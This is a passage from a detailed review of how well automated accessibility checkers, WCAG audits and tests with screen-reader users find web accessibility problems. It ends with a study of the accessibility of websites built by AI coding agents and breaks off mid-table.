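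Pool accepted every report as true. He argued that identifying false positives is partly a matter of judgement, and that a company may want to fix whatever a checker reports because lawyers reportedly use checkers to find sites to sue. That approach suits his employer's needs, but some of the extra issues each tool reported may not exist. If one of his tools had behaved like Equal Entry's scanner F, he would have counted hundreds of its reports as issues that no other tool found. He also had no expert audit to compare with, so his results show how little the tools overlap but not what share of the real problems the nine tools found together.

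### A million home pages

The largest count of accessibility errors comes from WebAIM, which every February runs its automated checker, WAVE, on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per page in 2026, up from 51 in 2025. *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure, up from 94.8%. Low-contrast text appeared on 83.9% of pages, images without a text alternative on 53.1%, and form fields without a label on 51%. Six basic types of error accounted for 96% of all detected errors.

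A count like this can establish the minimum share of pages that fail. WAVE examines each page after its scripts have run, and WebAIM (2025), in the report on the previous year's scan, says the errors WAVE counts are very likely to be real WCAG failures. If so, at most about 4% of popular home pages conform, and the true figure must be lower because WAVE can't detect every kind of failure. The scan also shows which easily detectable faults are most common, but it covers only home pages, so it leaves out most of the forms, shopping baskets and account pages where people complete tasks.

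The scan is much weaker evidence about causes. According to McSaveney, WebAIM thinks the rise in 2026 probably reflects greater use of outside frameworks and of "automated or AI-assisted coding practices". That may be right, but WAVE examines finished pages and can't detect who or what wrote them. The 2026 results are also almost the same as those from 2024, when pages averaged 56.8 errors and 95.9% of them failed. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would probably call the change in the share of failing pages normal variation. Random sampling error is tiny with a million pages, but the list of popular sites changes from year to year, and a single good year in 2025 would produce the same pattern.

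The growing use of ARIA can't explain much of the increase in errors that WebAIM found between 2025 and 2026. ARIA use grew by 27% in that time, but average errors rose only from 57 to 59 on pages with ARIA, compared with 27 to 42 on pages without it. Some sites will have moved from one group to the other, which makes the comparison less exact. Pages with ARIA still had more errors in 2026, but WebAIM warns that they are also more complex.

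The average is also a poor measure of how well a page works with a screen reader. In 2025, low-contrast text accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page, or 58%. Fixing the contrast would remove those errors but make no difference to a blind visitor using a screen reader.

Nobody can work out the total number of problems from the number WAVE detects, because each detection rate applies to a particular tool and mixture of faults, and the mixture on a million home pages is unknown. Dividing WAVE's average of 56.1 detected problems per home page by Deque's 57% suggests about 98 problems per page, while dividing it by the 10.6% that Equal Entry's best scanner found suggests about 530.

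## What do screen-reader users find that rule-based checks do not?

Testing a checker against the guidelines misses any problem that no guideline covers. Researchers can find these problems by watching disabled people use a site and checking whether a guideline would have prevented each problem they encounter. Power, Freire and colleagues did this with 32 blind people and 16 websites in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012). Only about half of the problems fell under any success criterion in WCAG 2.0, the current version at the time.

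### Matching each problem to a criterion

The participants worked in a laboratory at the University of York, using either the JAWS or Window-Eyes screen reader. Ten people tested each site. They attempted two or three ordinary tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax, and said aloud what they were thinking. Whenever they ran into a problem, they paused and rated it as cosmetic, minor, major or catastrophic.

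Participants encountered 1,383 instances of problems in the sessions and rated about half of them major or catastrophic. An instance is one person encountering one problem, so a single fault on a page could count several times.

The researchers then looked for a success criterion that clearly addressed each problem. If a criterion was only marginally relevant, they did not count the problem as covered. Where they found a clear match, they checked whether the page met the criterion. The results fall into three groups (the counts are calculated from the percentages):

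- **No criterion applied:** 49.6% of instances, or about 686.
- **A criterion applied and the page failed it:** 42.0%, or about 581.
- **A criterion applied and the page met it, but the user still had the problem:** 8.4%, or about 116.

These percentages describe the guidelines. Power and colleagues didn't test how many of the 581 failures a checker would detect. Even a specialist who audits strictly against WCAG will leave out a problem that no criterion covers. A checker may occasionally catch one, since some tools report broken links, which WCAG doesn't mention.

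### What the guidelines left out

These are the categories in which at least ten instances had no matching criterion:

| Problem | Instances | Not covered by WCAG 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Content on a page where users did not expect it | 99 | 99 |
| Content missing from a page where users expected it | 88 | 88 |
| Irrelevant content before the content needed for the task | 86 | 47 |
| No feedback, or too little, after an action | 72 | 23 |
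| Content that users could not make sense of | 65 | 21 |
| Functions that did not work as expected | 50 | 37 |
| Content organised against convention or common sense | 39 | 25 |
| Expected functions missing | 29 | 19 |
| Slow pages | 27 | 27 |
| No alternative to a document format such as PDF | 17 | 17 |
| Too many steps to find a page, or a similarly complex structure | 15 | 15 |
| Broken links | 10 | 10 |

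The two largest categories of problems concern where a site puts information. On a museum's site, participants followed a link to an object in the collection and expected to find out which room it was in, but the page didn't include that. On the Automobile Association's site, people looking for driving tips eventually found them under "Learn to Drive", where they hadn't expected them. A checker can confirm that such links work and have names, but it can't determine what the visitor was looking for.

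Irrelevant content matters more when someone has to listen to a page in order. One page about insurance explained at length why insurance was important before it summarised the plans. Criterion 2.4.1 requires a way to skip blocks that repeat across pages, such as a menu, but it does not cover an introduction that appears on only one page.

The silent chat panel is an example of missing feedback, because the user presses Send and hears nothing. *Disabled people and the Web* (Freire, 2012), the doctoral thesis behind the study, describes a similar case in which a site added an error message far from the point the screen reader had reached.

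Relying on conformance would miss the 116 instances on pages that met the relevant criterion, because even a perfect checker or auditor would have passed those pages. The largest group involved links. Participants could not tell where a link led in 117 instances, and in 41 of these the site had met criterion 2.4.4, on link purpose. That criterion lets the surrounding text explain a link, so a link labelled "More" can pass at the end of a clear sentence, even though someone who opens the screen reader's list of links hears only "More".

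Participants also reported problems with video in 16 instances where the site had met criterion 1.2.3 by providing a written description of what happens on screen. They wanted a spoken description on the soundtrack.

### Do conformant sites cause fewer problems?

Power and colleagues also asked whether people had fewer problems on sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0. They struggled to find such sites and ended up with one at level AAA and one at AA. They treated three others as conforming to level A, although each had a single fault that made it fail that level.

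The researchers found no significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that did not, and concluded that level A conformance "does not mean that users will encounter fewer problems". That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because a test on only 16 sites can easily miss a real difference. The published site totals give an average of 59 problems on the seven conformant sites and 108 on the other nine.

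The WCAG 2.0 calculation may also contain an error. Power and colleagues found a significant difference for the previous version, WCAG 1.0, with an average of 151 problems on non-conformant sites and 65 on sites at level A. Rerunning their analysis of variance on the published totals reproduces the WCAG 1.0 result exactly (F = 12.35). For WCAG 2.0, with the three near-misses counted as conformant, it gives F = 5.6, which would be significant at the usual 5% level, instead of the reported 2.35. The paper doesn't contain enough detail to explain the discrepancy, but its WCAG 2.0 result is poor evidence that conformance makes no difference.

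A second analysis, however, found that each user tended to have more problems on sites that violated more criteria (r = 0.54, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers excluded Ticketmaster because its users had so many problems. The result also depends heavily on Ford's site, which violated 33 criteria and caused 169 problems. On the published totals, the correlation drops to about 0.1 without Ford and rises to about 0.7 if Ticketmaster is put back. So the worst sites by WCAG were also the worst to use, but among the other 14, the number of violated criteria was a poor predictor of how much trouble people had.

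The number of individual violations did not correlate significantly with the number of problems users had. The website of JISC, a British education body, had 216 violations and caused 51 problems, while the British Museum's had 86 violations and caused 156 problems. Many checkers report this kind of total, and a team that cuts it from 200 to 50 may have made little difference to a blind visitor.

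Conformance levels don't reliably show which faults are most serious either. Freire describes a small 2007 study by Harrison and Petrie in which users rated six problems as catastrophic. None of the six came under the highest of WCAG 1.0's three priorities.

### Earlier studies and W3C's objection

*The Web* (2004), the report of a formal investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, had already found that guidelines miss many problems. Researchers at City University in London asked 50 people who were blind, partially sighted, dyslexic, deaf or hard of hearing, or physically impaired to attempt 913 tasks on 100 websites. Blind participants succeeded in 53% of their tasks, compared with an average of 82% for the other groups. The tests revealed 585 problems, of which 45% violated none of the 65 checkpoints in WCAG 1.0.

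W3C (2004) objected on the day the report came out, saying its guidelines covered 95% of the reported barriers, 77% under WCAG and 18% under separate guidelines for browsers and media players. Brewer (2004), who directed W3C's accessibility work, explained that without a response, people might decide the guidelines were not worth implementing. The web developer Marcotte (2004), in *DRC?*, had already taken the 45% as a sign of a shortcoming in the guidelines themselves.

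W3C had a point about browsers, because a website's author can't fix a fault in the visitor's software. But its 95% covers only the most common problems, which the Commission had listed under broad headings such as "cluttered and complex page structures". Finding a checkpoint related to such a heading is much easier than showing that a particular cluttered page violated it, and the Commission's 45% refers to actual violations.

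The same issue affects a study that Freire cites as contrary evidence. Ruth-Janneck surveyed disabled people about the problems they commonly met and found that WCAG covered most of them. Freire objects that the study matched the problems to WCAG's general guidelines rather than its testable success criteria. Matching problems this loosely makes WCAG seem to cover more of them.

The lowest estimate comes from a small Norwegian study, first published in 2008. In *Validating WCAG versions 1.0 and 2.0 through usability testing with disabled users*, Rømen and Svanæs (2012) tested two municipal websites with seven disabled people and six others. Applying WCAG 1.0 could have identified only 27% of the accessibility problems, and applying WCAG 2.0 about 32%. Adjusting for the small number of participants raised these figures to 42% and 49%. According to Freire, only two of the seven disabled participants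 were totally blind and the two sites were very similar, so the study is weak evidence about screen-reader users in particular.

| Study | Disabled participants | Sites | What it counted | Share covered by WCAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability Rights Commission | 50, with various impairments | 100 | Problems | 55% (1.0) |
| Rømen and Svanæs | 7, with various impairments | 2 | Distinct problems | 27% (1.0), about 32% (2.0) |
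| Power and colleagues | 32, all blind | 16 | Instances of problems | 43% (1.0), 50% (2.0) |

The three studies can't be compared exactly because they differ in participants, sites and units. But in all three, the guidelines missed a large share of the problems users had, and the two that also tried WCAG 2.0 found only a modest improvement.

### What this implies for checkers

An automated checker can miss a user's problem because no criterion covers it, or because the tool fails to detect a violation of a criterion that does. It is tempting to multiply the two rates. If WCAG covers 50.4% of users' problems and a checker finds Deque's 57% of violations, then of the 1,383 instances it would find:

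1,383 × 0.504 × 0.57 ≈ 397, or 29%

This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different samples and count different things. Power and colleagues counted each time a blind participant ran into a problem on 16 British sites. Deque counted faults in its own customers' pages, whether or not anyone ran into them. A fault that stops ten people would count ten times in the first study and once in the second. The multiplication also assumes that checkers are as good at finding faults that trouble blind people as they are at finding other faults.

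That assumption probably makes the 29% estimate too high. In about 116 of the 697 covered instances, the page had met the criterion, so a checker had nothing to detect. Removing them leaves 581, and 57% of those is 331, or 24% of the total. If we instead use Deque's rate without text contrast, which is 46%, the estimate falls to 267 instances, or 19%.

The Disability Rights Commission's figures give an estimate that relies less on combining unrelated studies. Experts inspected 20 of its sites and found that the tool would have missed 69% of the problems that related to a checkpoint, or 38% of all problems, unless someone followed up its warnings by hand. Since 55% of all problems related to a checkpoint, the tool could have found about 17% of all problems by itself. Following up the warnings would have been tedious, since 95% of those the experts checked were not violations. The tool was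 a 2004 product and many of the participants could see, so it is partly luck that 17% is so close to 19%.

### Are these accessibility problems at all?

When Power and colleagues' paper appeared, several accessibility specialists discussed it on WebAIM's mailing list. Andrew Kirkpatrick accepted that the problems were real but doubted that an accessibility standard should cover them. Watson (2012) went through the six categories that WCAG 2.0 missed entirely, arguing that slow pages and broken links affect everyone and that a case for prohibiting broken links in WCAG would apply equally to factual errors. Watson considered it subjective whether content is where people expect it, and thought this was better settled by usability methods such as card sorting, in which people group a site's topics in a way that makes sense to them.

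Birkir Gunnarsson called the paper "a good usability study, but not a good accessibility one". He wondered whether the participants knew how to navigate by headings, and gave the example of a page where reaching the article took almost 80 presses of the down arrow unless the user jumped to the main heading. Poor technique may explain some of the problems, though 18 of the 32 participants rated themselves as advanced or expert with their screen readers. Garaventa (2012) replied that user experience was a real factor, but that businesses could easily use it as an excuse to treat accessibility as somebody else's problem.

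Power and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that web accessibility means that disabled people can use the web, so every problem that stops them counts. They also pointed out that WCAG already includes general usability matters, such as helping people identify their errors.

One way to approach the dispute is to see whether sighted people have the same problems. Petrie and Kheir (2007), in *The relationship between accessibility and usability of websites*, gave six blind and six sighted people the same tasks on the websites of two mobile phone companies. Only about 15% of the problems affected both groups. Freire reports the split for each site:

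| Website | Blind participants only | Sighted participants only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| T-Mobile | 57.5% | 31.9% | 10.6% |

By this count, the sighted group had only about a fifth of the blind group's problems on Orange and a sixth on T-Mobile. The true overlap is probably larger, because with six people in each group, a shared problem could easily turn up in only one of them by chance. The figures also don't show which problems WCAG covered, so we can't tell from them whether the problems it misses are mostly general. Still, they are evidence against attributing most of blind people's problems to ordinary bad design.

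Watson is right that a slow or badly organised site is bad for everyone, but people who have to listen to it lose more time. The Disability Rights Commission timed blind and sighted people on six websites, three with high accessibility ratings and three with low ones. Sighted people took an average of 36 seconds per task on the high-rated sites and 52 on the low-rated ones, while blind people took 114 and 173. Tasks took roughly half as long again on the low-rated sites for both groups, which added 16 seconds for sighted people and 59 for blind people. Shared problems may also differ in severity. On one of the two sites, blind participants rated them as significantly more severe than sighted participants did.

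The critics and the researchers were partly answering different questions. Different people must be able to check a standard's requirements and get the same result, and W3C said in its 2004 reply that it considers how precisely a proposed requirement can be tested. "Put information where visitors will look for it" can't be checked that consistently, so there is a good case for leaving it out of WCAG. But someone who wants to know whether blind people can use a particular product still needs to find out if information isn't where they look for it, whatever that problem is called.

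The choice of label also affects the numbers less than the argument might suggest. The six categories that Watson discussed account for 256 of the 1,383 instances. If we accept the objection in full and remove them all, WCAG 2.0's coverage rises from 50% to 62%, and more than a third of the remaining problems still have no matching criterion.

### What newer versions of WCAG changed

Researchers still use the 2012 figures. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026), a paper on AI agents that repair web pages, cites them as evidence that conformance and users' experience diverge. But W3C has updated WCAG twice since then, and some of the gaps have narrowed.

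The most relevant addition to WCAG for screen-reader users is criterion 4.1.3, on status messages, added in version 2.1 in 2018. In Power and colleagues' data, 23 of the 72 instances of missing feedback had no matching criterion. Even if 4.1.3 covered all 23, total coverage would rise by less than two percentage points.

*Flow-A11y* (2026) lists the main additions in WCAG 2.2. Some concern keyboard focus that is hidden or hard to see, or actions that require dragging, and these mostly help people who can see the screen. Others could help screen-reader users directly by requiring sites to put help in a consistent place, avoid asking for the same information twice in one process, and offer a way to log in that does not depend on a memory test or puzzle. None of the additions requires a site to put content where people expect it or to move irrelevant text out of the way, so the largest gaps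 from 2012 remain. Only a new study could establish exactly how much WCAG 2.2 covers, particularly since websites have also changed.

### Recent comparisons of tool scores and users' reports

In a survey of Bangladeshi websites by Era and colleagues, two automated tools ranked government and non-government sites in opposite orders. WAVE found fewer errors on government sites (an average of 26 against 47), yet 82.5% of respondents said non-government sites were easier to navigate and only 2.9% chose government sites. Squidler, which moves through a site and tries out its functions, matched the respondents' preference, finding an average of 16 functional faults on government sites and fewer than four on non-government ones. The respondents weren't screen-reader users and rated only 20 of the 207 sites, so this is at most a hint that a tool that tries to use a site comes closer to people's experience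 than one that inspects its code.

Yu, Ryskeldiev and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation*, made a more direct comparison. They built a browser extension that uses a language model to repair shopping sites in two ways. One changes the HTML tags but keeps the layout, while the other rewrites the page and can move its sections around. They ran three checkers on the original and repaired pages, then asked 15 screen-reader users to shop for a blender on all three versions of the site Mercari. The violations here are totals for its home, search and product pages:

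| Version of Mercari | Lighthouse | SortSite | AChecker | Users' average rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 13 | 17 | 3.14 |
| Tags changed | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4.57 |
| Page rewritten | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5.00 |

The checkers and the users ranked the three versions in the same order, so the violation counts were a useful guide here. Participants also found the product description fastest on the rewritten page and slowest on the original. The ratings need some caution, because the paper's introduction mentions only seven testers and 15 whole-number ratings cannot average 3.14.

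Thirteen of the 15 participants said that the rewritten page gave them the best experience, a preference that the counts don't explain. They particularly praised it for putting the product's name and details before the reviews and for adding a heading, "Purchase options", above the buttons for buying. No standard rule requires either feature. Participants complained that the original page used headings for minor categories but not for product names, so pressing H to jump between headings took them through a list of departments and skipped the blenders. A checker can test whether a heading is coded correctly, but participants showed which words needed to be headings when they tried to buy something.

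## What does testing with screen-reader users miss?

Testing with screen-reader users can miss information that never reaches them, because it is harder for them to report something they don't know is there. If a shop gives its delivery date only in a picture without a text alternative, a blind customer may reasonably conclude that the shop doesn't give a date. Users can more easily tell a researcher that a page needs more headings, because they notice when they can't find their way around.

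### Barriers that users cannot perceive

*The Effects of "Not Knowing What You Don't Know" on Web Accessibility* (Bigham, Lin and Savage, 2017) studied this uncertainty with 30 blind and 30 sighted people, who each looked for information on eight web pages. The information was simple to find in easy tasks, and hidden or badly structured in hard tasks. In inaccessible tasks, it was on the page but a screen reader could not access it, and in impossible tasks it wasn't there at all. The blind participants took part remotely, using their own screen readers and settings.

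According to A11y Paradise, a site that summarises accessibility research, blind participants completed 95.1% of the easy tasks, 37.7% of the hard ones and 24.6% of the inaccessible ones. They often mistook hard, inaccessible and impossible tasks for one another, while sighted participants classified them accurately. Blind participants blamed bad HTML design for their difficulties 31% of the time, accessibility faults 25% and themselves 13%.

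The time people spent doesn't show that blind participants couldn't distinguish inaccessible tasks from impossible ones, although the summary also treats it as evidence of this. Blind participants spent 30% longer on impossible tasks than on inaccessible ones (an average of 223.7 seconds versus 172.5), and sighted participants spent 31% longer (110.6 versus 84.2). How the participants classified the tasks is better evidence.

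Whether a user test catches this kind of barrier depends on the task. A researcher who knows that the delivery date is on the page and asks people to find it will see them fail. If the researcher instead asks them to explore the page and describe any problems, perhaps nobody will mention the date. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision users stayed unaware of functions that an inaccessible interface never exposed to them.

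In a study of four Basque restaurant websites, testing with blind people may have mostly missed inaccessible content. Aizpurua, Harper and Vigo (2016), in *Exploring the Relationship between Web Accessibility and User Experience*, asked 11 blind people to use the sites and then interviewed them. On one site, all seven menu links were named "image". Another had Flash content that screen readers couldn't reach, and it met only 36% of the WCAG 2.0 criteria at level AA, the lowest share of the four. When the researchers searched the interviews for comments that a site was poor or unsatisfactory, they found at least one from every participant about the site with the "image" links, but comments from only one person about the Flash site. A likely reason is that people could hear the bad links but not the Flash content, so they had less to complain about on the Flash site.

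### What participants report

Even when participants do run into a barrier, their opinions can mislead researchers. *Are Users the Gold Standard for Accessibility Evaluation?* (Aizpurua, Arrue and colleagues, 2014) describes what appear to be the same sessions. Most participants considered one of the sites very accessible although it had significant violations. People with intermediate skills tended to blame themselves for problems, so they rated bad sites too highly. Beginners more often blamed the site or the screen reader but misidentified the cause; one tried to fix a problem with Adobe Flash by ejecting a USB flash drive.

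Freire found a similar effect when pages made assistive software freeze. Partially sighted participants reported this as a fault in the website. Blind participants whose screen readers froze blamed the screen reader and did not want to report a problem with the site. Low expectations can also keep testers from reporting problems. Testers told the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) that they were so used to highly inaccessible sites that any site they could use at all seemed incredibly good.

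Skill affects what people can do as well as what they say. *Study of conditions of use of E-services accessible to visually disabled persons* (2007) found that blind experts used their experience to compensate for a badly designed interface, while blind novices were almost helpless. In Bigham's study, some participants solved inaccessible tasks by reading the page's HTML or running text recognition on its pictures. A researcher who recorded only success would conclude that those pages worked for about a quarter of people, even though most blind users lack the technical knowledge for such workarounds.

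Recruiting a mixture of skill levels is hard because people are poor judges of their own skill. In the restaurant study, the researchers' assessment matched the participant's own for only four of 11 participants. Six had underrated themselves and one had overrated herself.

Individual users' ratings of a problem's severity are not much more dependable. Freire compared ratings for 149 problems that at least two blind people had encountered. For about 13% of these, one person called the problem cosmetic and another called it catastrophic. A team that tests with one or two people could easily fix problems in the wrong order.

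The people running the session affect the results too. W3C recommends that facilitators be closely involved, which can help them find out why someone is stuck. But a facilitator who says "try further down the page" may turn a failure into a success by giving help the person won't have at home. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (2026), which presents a new kind of screen reader for phones, acknowledges that participants may have rated the tool more kindly because the researchers who built it conducted the interviews.

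### How many participants are enough?

Even with frank participants and a careful facilitator, a small test will miss problems by chance. Suppose a problem affects a proportion *p* of users. The chance that one participant doesn't run into it is 1 − *p*. If the participants are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person meets it is therefore:

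1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a problem that affects 31% of users and a test with five people, this is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. Rarer problems are much easier to miss:

| Share of users affected | 3 participants | 5 participants | 10 participants | 15 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 67% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 54% |

The figure of 31% comes from Nielsen (2000), *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, which gave it as the typical share of a design's problems that a single participant reveals and concluded that five people would find about 85% of them. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* limits this result to problems that affect at least 31% of users, and to the same tasks and kind of users. The number of rarer problems that remain is unknown.

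The 31% is also an average of rates that varied widely. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to 11 evaluations, six of which were inspections by evaluators rather than tests with users. The rates ranged from 12% to 58%. The lowest was for a set of office programs, where 15 participants met 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. At a rate of 12%, five people would find 47% of the problems. An AI coding assistant inside a full programming editor is probably more like those office programs than like a telephone banking service, which was another of the 11 systems.

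Freire's data suggest that 31% is too high for blind people using websites. He grouped the 1,383 problem instances that blind participants had into 771 distinct problems. Ten blind people tested each site, so the average problem occurred fewer than two times per ten people, a rate of about 18%. The true average must be lower, because the count leaves out problems that none of the ten met. Even at 18%, five participants would find only 63% of the problems.

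The formula assumes that every participant is equally likely to meet the problem, which is a poor assumption for screen-reader users because they differ in their software and skill. Suppose a fault stops half of novices but only 2% of experts, and the site has equal numbers of each. The average rate is 26%, so the formula predicts a 78% chance that a test with five people will reveal the fault. If all five are experts, the chance is 10%.

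The choice of screen reader can reduce the chance of finding a fault to zero. If only Apple's VoiceOver fails to announce a button, a test with JAWS users will never reveal the fault, however many take part. Ten of the 11 people in the restaurant study used JAWS. Adding a second VoiceOver user would have done more to reveal VoiceOver-only faults than adding five more JAWS users.

Nielsen accepts that the formula holds only for comparable users, and recommends testing at least three people from each group when a product has several distinct groups of users. Testing novices and experts on each of three screen readers would therefore take at least 18 people. Each group of three would still have only a 27% chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of its members, although many problems affect several groups and so have more chances to appear.

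He also has a good argument for small tests. A team that can afford 15 participants learns more from three rounds of five, fixing what it finds after each round, than from one large study. Fixing the obvious faults first lets people in later rounds get far enough to find the deeper ones. But this works only if later rounds include different kinds of people, because three rounds with expert JAWS users would all miss the same kinds of problems.

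### What happens outside the sessions

Testing with screen-reader users misses many problems that affect people with other disabilities. Freire's full study included 32 blind, 19 partially sighted and 13 dyslexic people, who encountered 1,513 distinct problems on the same 16 websites. Blind participants encountered 771 of these, so a study with only blind people would have missed the other 742, or 49%. More than 83% of the problems affected only one of the three groups. Some of this is due to chance, since a problem that affects few people will often turn up in only one group, but much of it is due to the groups' different disabilities. For example, 29 of the 30 problems with how images looked affected only partially sighted people, and all 20 cases where a page lacked a heading it needed affected only blind people.

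Contrast is the clearest example. A blind participant can't report pale grey text, whether a designer or an AI assistant chose the colour. A test with screen-reader users would also miss problems caused by black text on a white background, which has the highest possible contrast. Seven of the 13 dyslexic participants had trouble with it, and some reported headaches after reading long passages.

User tests also cover little of a large product. Someone who deletes an unshared file never sees the warning that appears for shared files, so the test misses any fault in that warning unless the researcher included a shared file. Most studies have time for only a few tasks. In *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure*, ten people each attempted four tasks, and every task took place on a single page.

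User test results also go out of date. If a developer changes the icons a week after the last session and accidentally removes the delete button's name, the test report will still describe a button that people could use. Nielsen warns that a redesign meant to fix one problem may introduce another. Ge and colleagues note that user studies take too many resources to cover every page, every route through a site and every update.

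Finally, a successful test doesn't show that a product conforms to WCAG. All the participants might complete their tasks on a site that has pale text, uncaptioned videos and a broken form on a page they never visited. W3C advises that reports of studies with only blind participants should state that the study did not evaluate conformance. Conversely, *User participation in digital accessibility evaluations* notes that W3C's formal method for evaluating conformance, published in 2014, doesn't require user involvement. An organisation facing a court order like Carrefour's would need an audit even if its user tests had gone well.

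### Can audits and checkers fill the gaps?

Supporters of user testing can reply that nobody proposes to use it alone, and that an audit or an automated checker can cover what it leaves out. For many faults this is true, and the other methods are far cheaper:

| Fault | Why a test with screen-reader users misses it | Cheaper way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Pale text on a white background | Participants can't see it | A checker calculates the contrast |
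| A nameless button on one page out of 300 | No task leads to that page | A checker scans every page |
| A label that yesterday's update removed | The sessions were last month | A checker runs after every change |
| A price in a picture whose text alternative is "Summer offer" | Participants don't know that there is a price | An auditor compares the picture with its text |
| A video without captions | Participants can hear it | An auditor plays the video |

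*Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes how the staff of some large university courses ran axe-core on several course and research websites, both on their own computers and automatically whenever someone changed a site. They found and fixed more than 1,000 separate issues on over 300 pages, with no false positives. Low contrast was among the most common issues, especially in the coloured text of program code. Blind participants couldn't have reported low contrast, and no realistic number of sessions would have covered all the pages. The staff still had to check by hand whether text alternatives and reading order were correct.

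Checkers can also find some faults that appear only when someone uses the page. Ge and colleagues' tool presses keys at random and tests whether the page responds correctly, for example, whether keyboard focus moves into a newly opened dialog. On 31 websites modelled on real ones, it reported 309 failures, of which the researchers confirmed 274. A tool like this can run all night and open dialogs that no researcher thought to include in a task, but it can't determine whether a user would understand them.

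User testing alone needs about 18 participants to have an 85% chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of users. In 1993, Nielsen and Landauer collected estimates of what user tests cost. One estimate was $2,600 plus $410 per participant, and another was $8,000 plus $2,000 per participant. A test with 18 participants would therefore have cost between about $10,000 and $44,000 at 1993 prices. If the problem is a button with no accessible name, axe-core can find it for free.

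W3C suggests doing an initial review before testing with users, to remove known barriers and identify areas of concern. The sessions can then focus on problems that only a user can reveal, rather than on problems like missing labels. An expert who has seen how people with different disabilities use the web can also consider a wider range of disabilities than one participant can.

The reply is weaker for problems that no rule covers, which were about half of the problems in Power and colleagues' study. User tests are the main way to find these, but only on the pages that participants visit. If an option on a large product's settings page is somewhere nobody would look, and no task involves that option, all three methods can miss the problem. An auditor with broad experience may notice and mention it, but the guidelines don't require that.

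Such problems can matter almost as much as outright inaccessibility. Bigham's blind participants completed 37.7% of the tasks in which the information was available but hard to find, and 24.6% of those in which their screen readers couldn't reach it. Someone who gives up on a badly organised page may also decide that the information isn't there, and so never report the problem.

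## Is the code that AI assistants write accessible, and do checkers and blind testers agree about it?

Coding agents rarely produce a fully accessible website, even when instructed to. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had agents build 90 websites, and automated checkers found WCAG violations on every one. Three blind testers also had problems on every site they tried, but the number of violations the checkers found poorly predicted the number of problems the testers had.

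"Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write the code, often without reading it. People who work this way judge a site by looking at it and trying it out, so they are unlikely to notice a button that has no name in the accessibility tree.

### Ninety websites and three checkers

Huq and colleagues combined three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max), and varied how much reasoning the models did. The agents built 30 versions of each of three sites: a course catalogue, a meal planner with long forms and a calendar, and a travel journal with charts of the trip's costs. The prompts described the features but did not ask for accessibility.

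For each site, a script carried out typical tasks, such as creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan, and saved snapshots of the page along the way. The snapshots let axe-core, IBM's Equal Access and QualWeb test forms and menus that appear only after someone has used the page. The researchers merged the checkers' reports about the same element. The scripts also tested whether the features worked. People repeated these functional tests by hand on nine sites, and their final verdicts matched the automated ones in 126 of 129 cases.

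The sites worked well, with 80 of the 90 passing every functional test. But the average site had 80 faulty elements, under 3.6 different success criteria. These were the criteria that sites failed most often:

| Criterion | Sites that failed it, of 90 | Average faulty elements on those sites |
|---|---|---|
| Text contrast (1.4.3) | 90 | 62.7 |
| Name, role and value of controls (4.1.2) | 58 | 14.9 |
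| Structure and relationships in the code (1.3.1) | 37 | 5.4 |
| Visible label included in the name (2.5.3) | 36 | 8.7 |
| Language of the page (3.1.1) | 29 | 1.0 |
| Keyboard operation (2.1.1) | 22 | 1.3 |
| Text alternatives (1.1.1) | 21 | 7.0 |

Contrast problems affected 78% of the faulty elements. Huq and colleagues think many came from a single pale colour that the agent chose for secondary text and reused across the site. Excluding contrast problems, about 18 faulty elements per site remain.

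Many of those 18 could affect a screen-reader user. On 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels. On 18 of the 30 catalogues, a keyboard user couldn't reach a scrollable region. Charts had faults in 25 of the 30 travel journals.

On average, the agents took 79 actions per site and used 38 of them to check their own work. None of these checks tested accessibility. Researchers could read the model's reasoning in 81 runs. The model mentioned accessibility in 39 of them, but those runs did not score significantly better.

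Which model wrote the code made a significant difference. On the study's accessibility score, which runs from 0 to 100, Sonnet averaged 92.9, DeepSeek 90.2, Qwen 89.2 and GPT 84.8. The averages for the three agents were all between 88.9 and 89.9, and those for low, medium and high reasoning effort were between 88.1 and 89.5. Neither of these differences was significant. (The paper gives the same p-value, 0.823, for both, which may be a slip, but differences this small would be hard to tell from chance anyway.)

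Each model's average comes from only nine sites. When the researchers ran the same combination of agent, model and effort three times, the best and worst results differed by 6.6 points on average, almost as much as the gap between Sonnet and GPT. So a developer who builds one site could easily get a worse result from the better model. Huq and colleagues also warn that the ranking may not hold for future versions.

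### What the score counts

The accessibility score combines two fractions:

score = 100 × (1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

Violation prevalence (VP) is the share of interface elements with a detected violation. Criterion breadth (CB) is the number of different success criteria the site violates divided by the number the tools cover. The researchers included CB so that one fault repeated many times would not dominate the result.

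Suppose two sites each have 500 elements, and the checkers cover 40 criteria:

| Site | VP | CB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty elements under 4 criteria | 50/500 = 0.1 | 4/40 = 0.1 | 90 |
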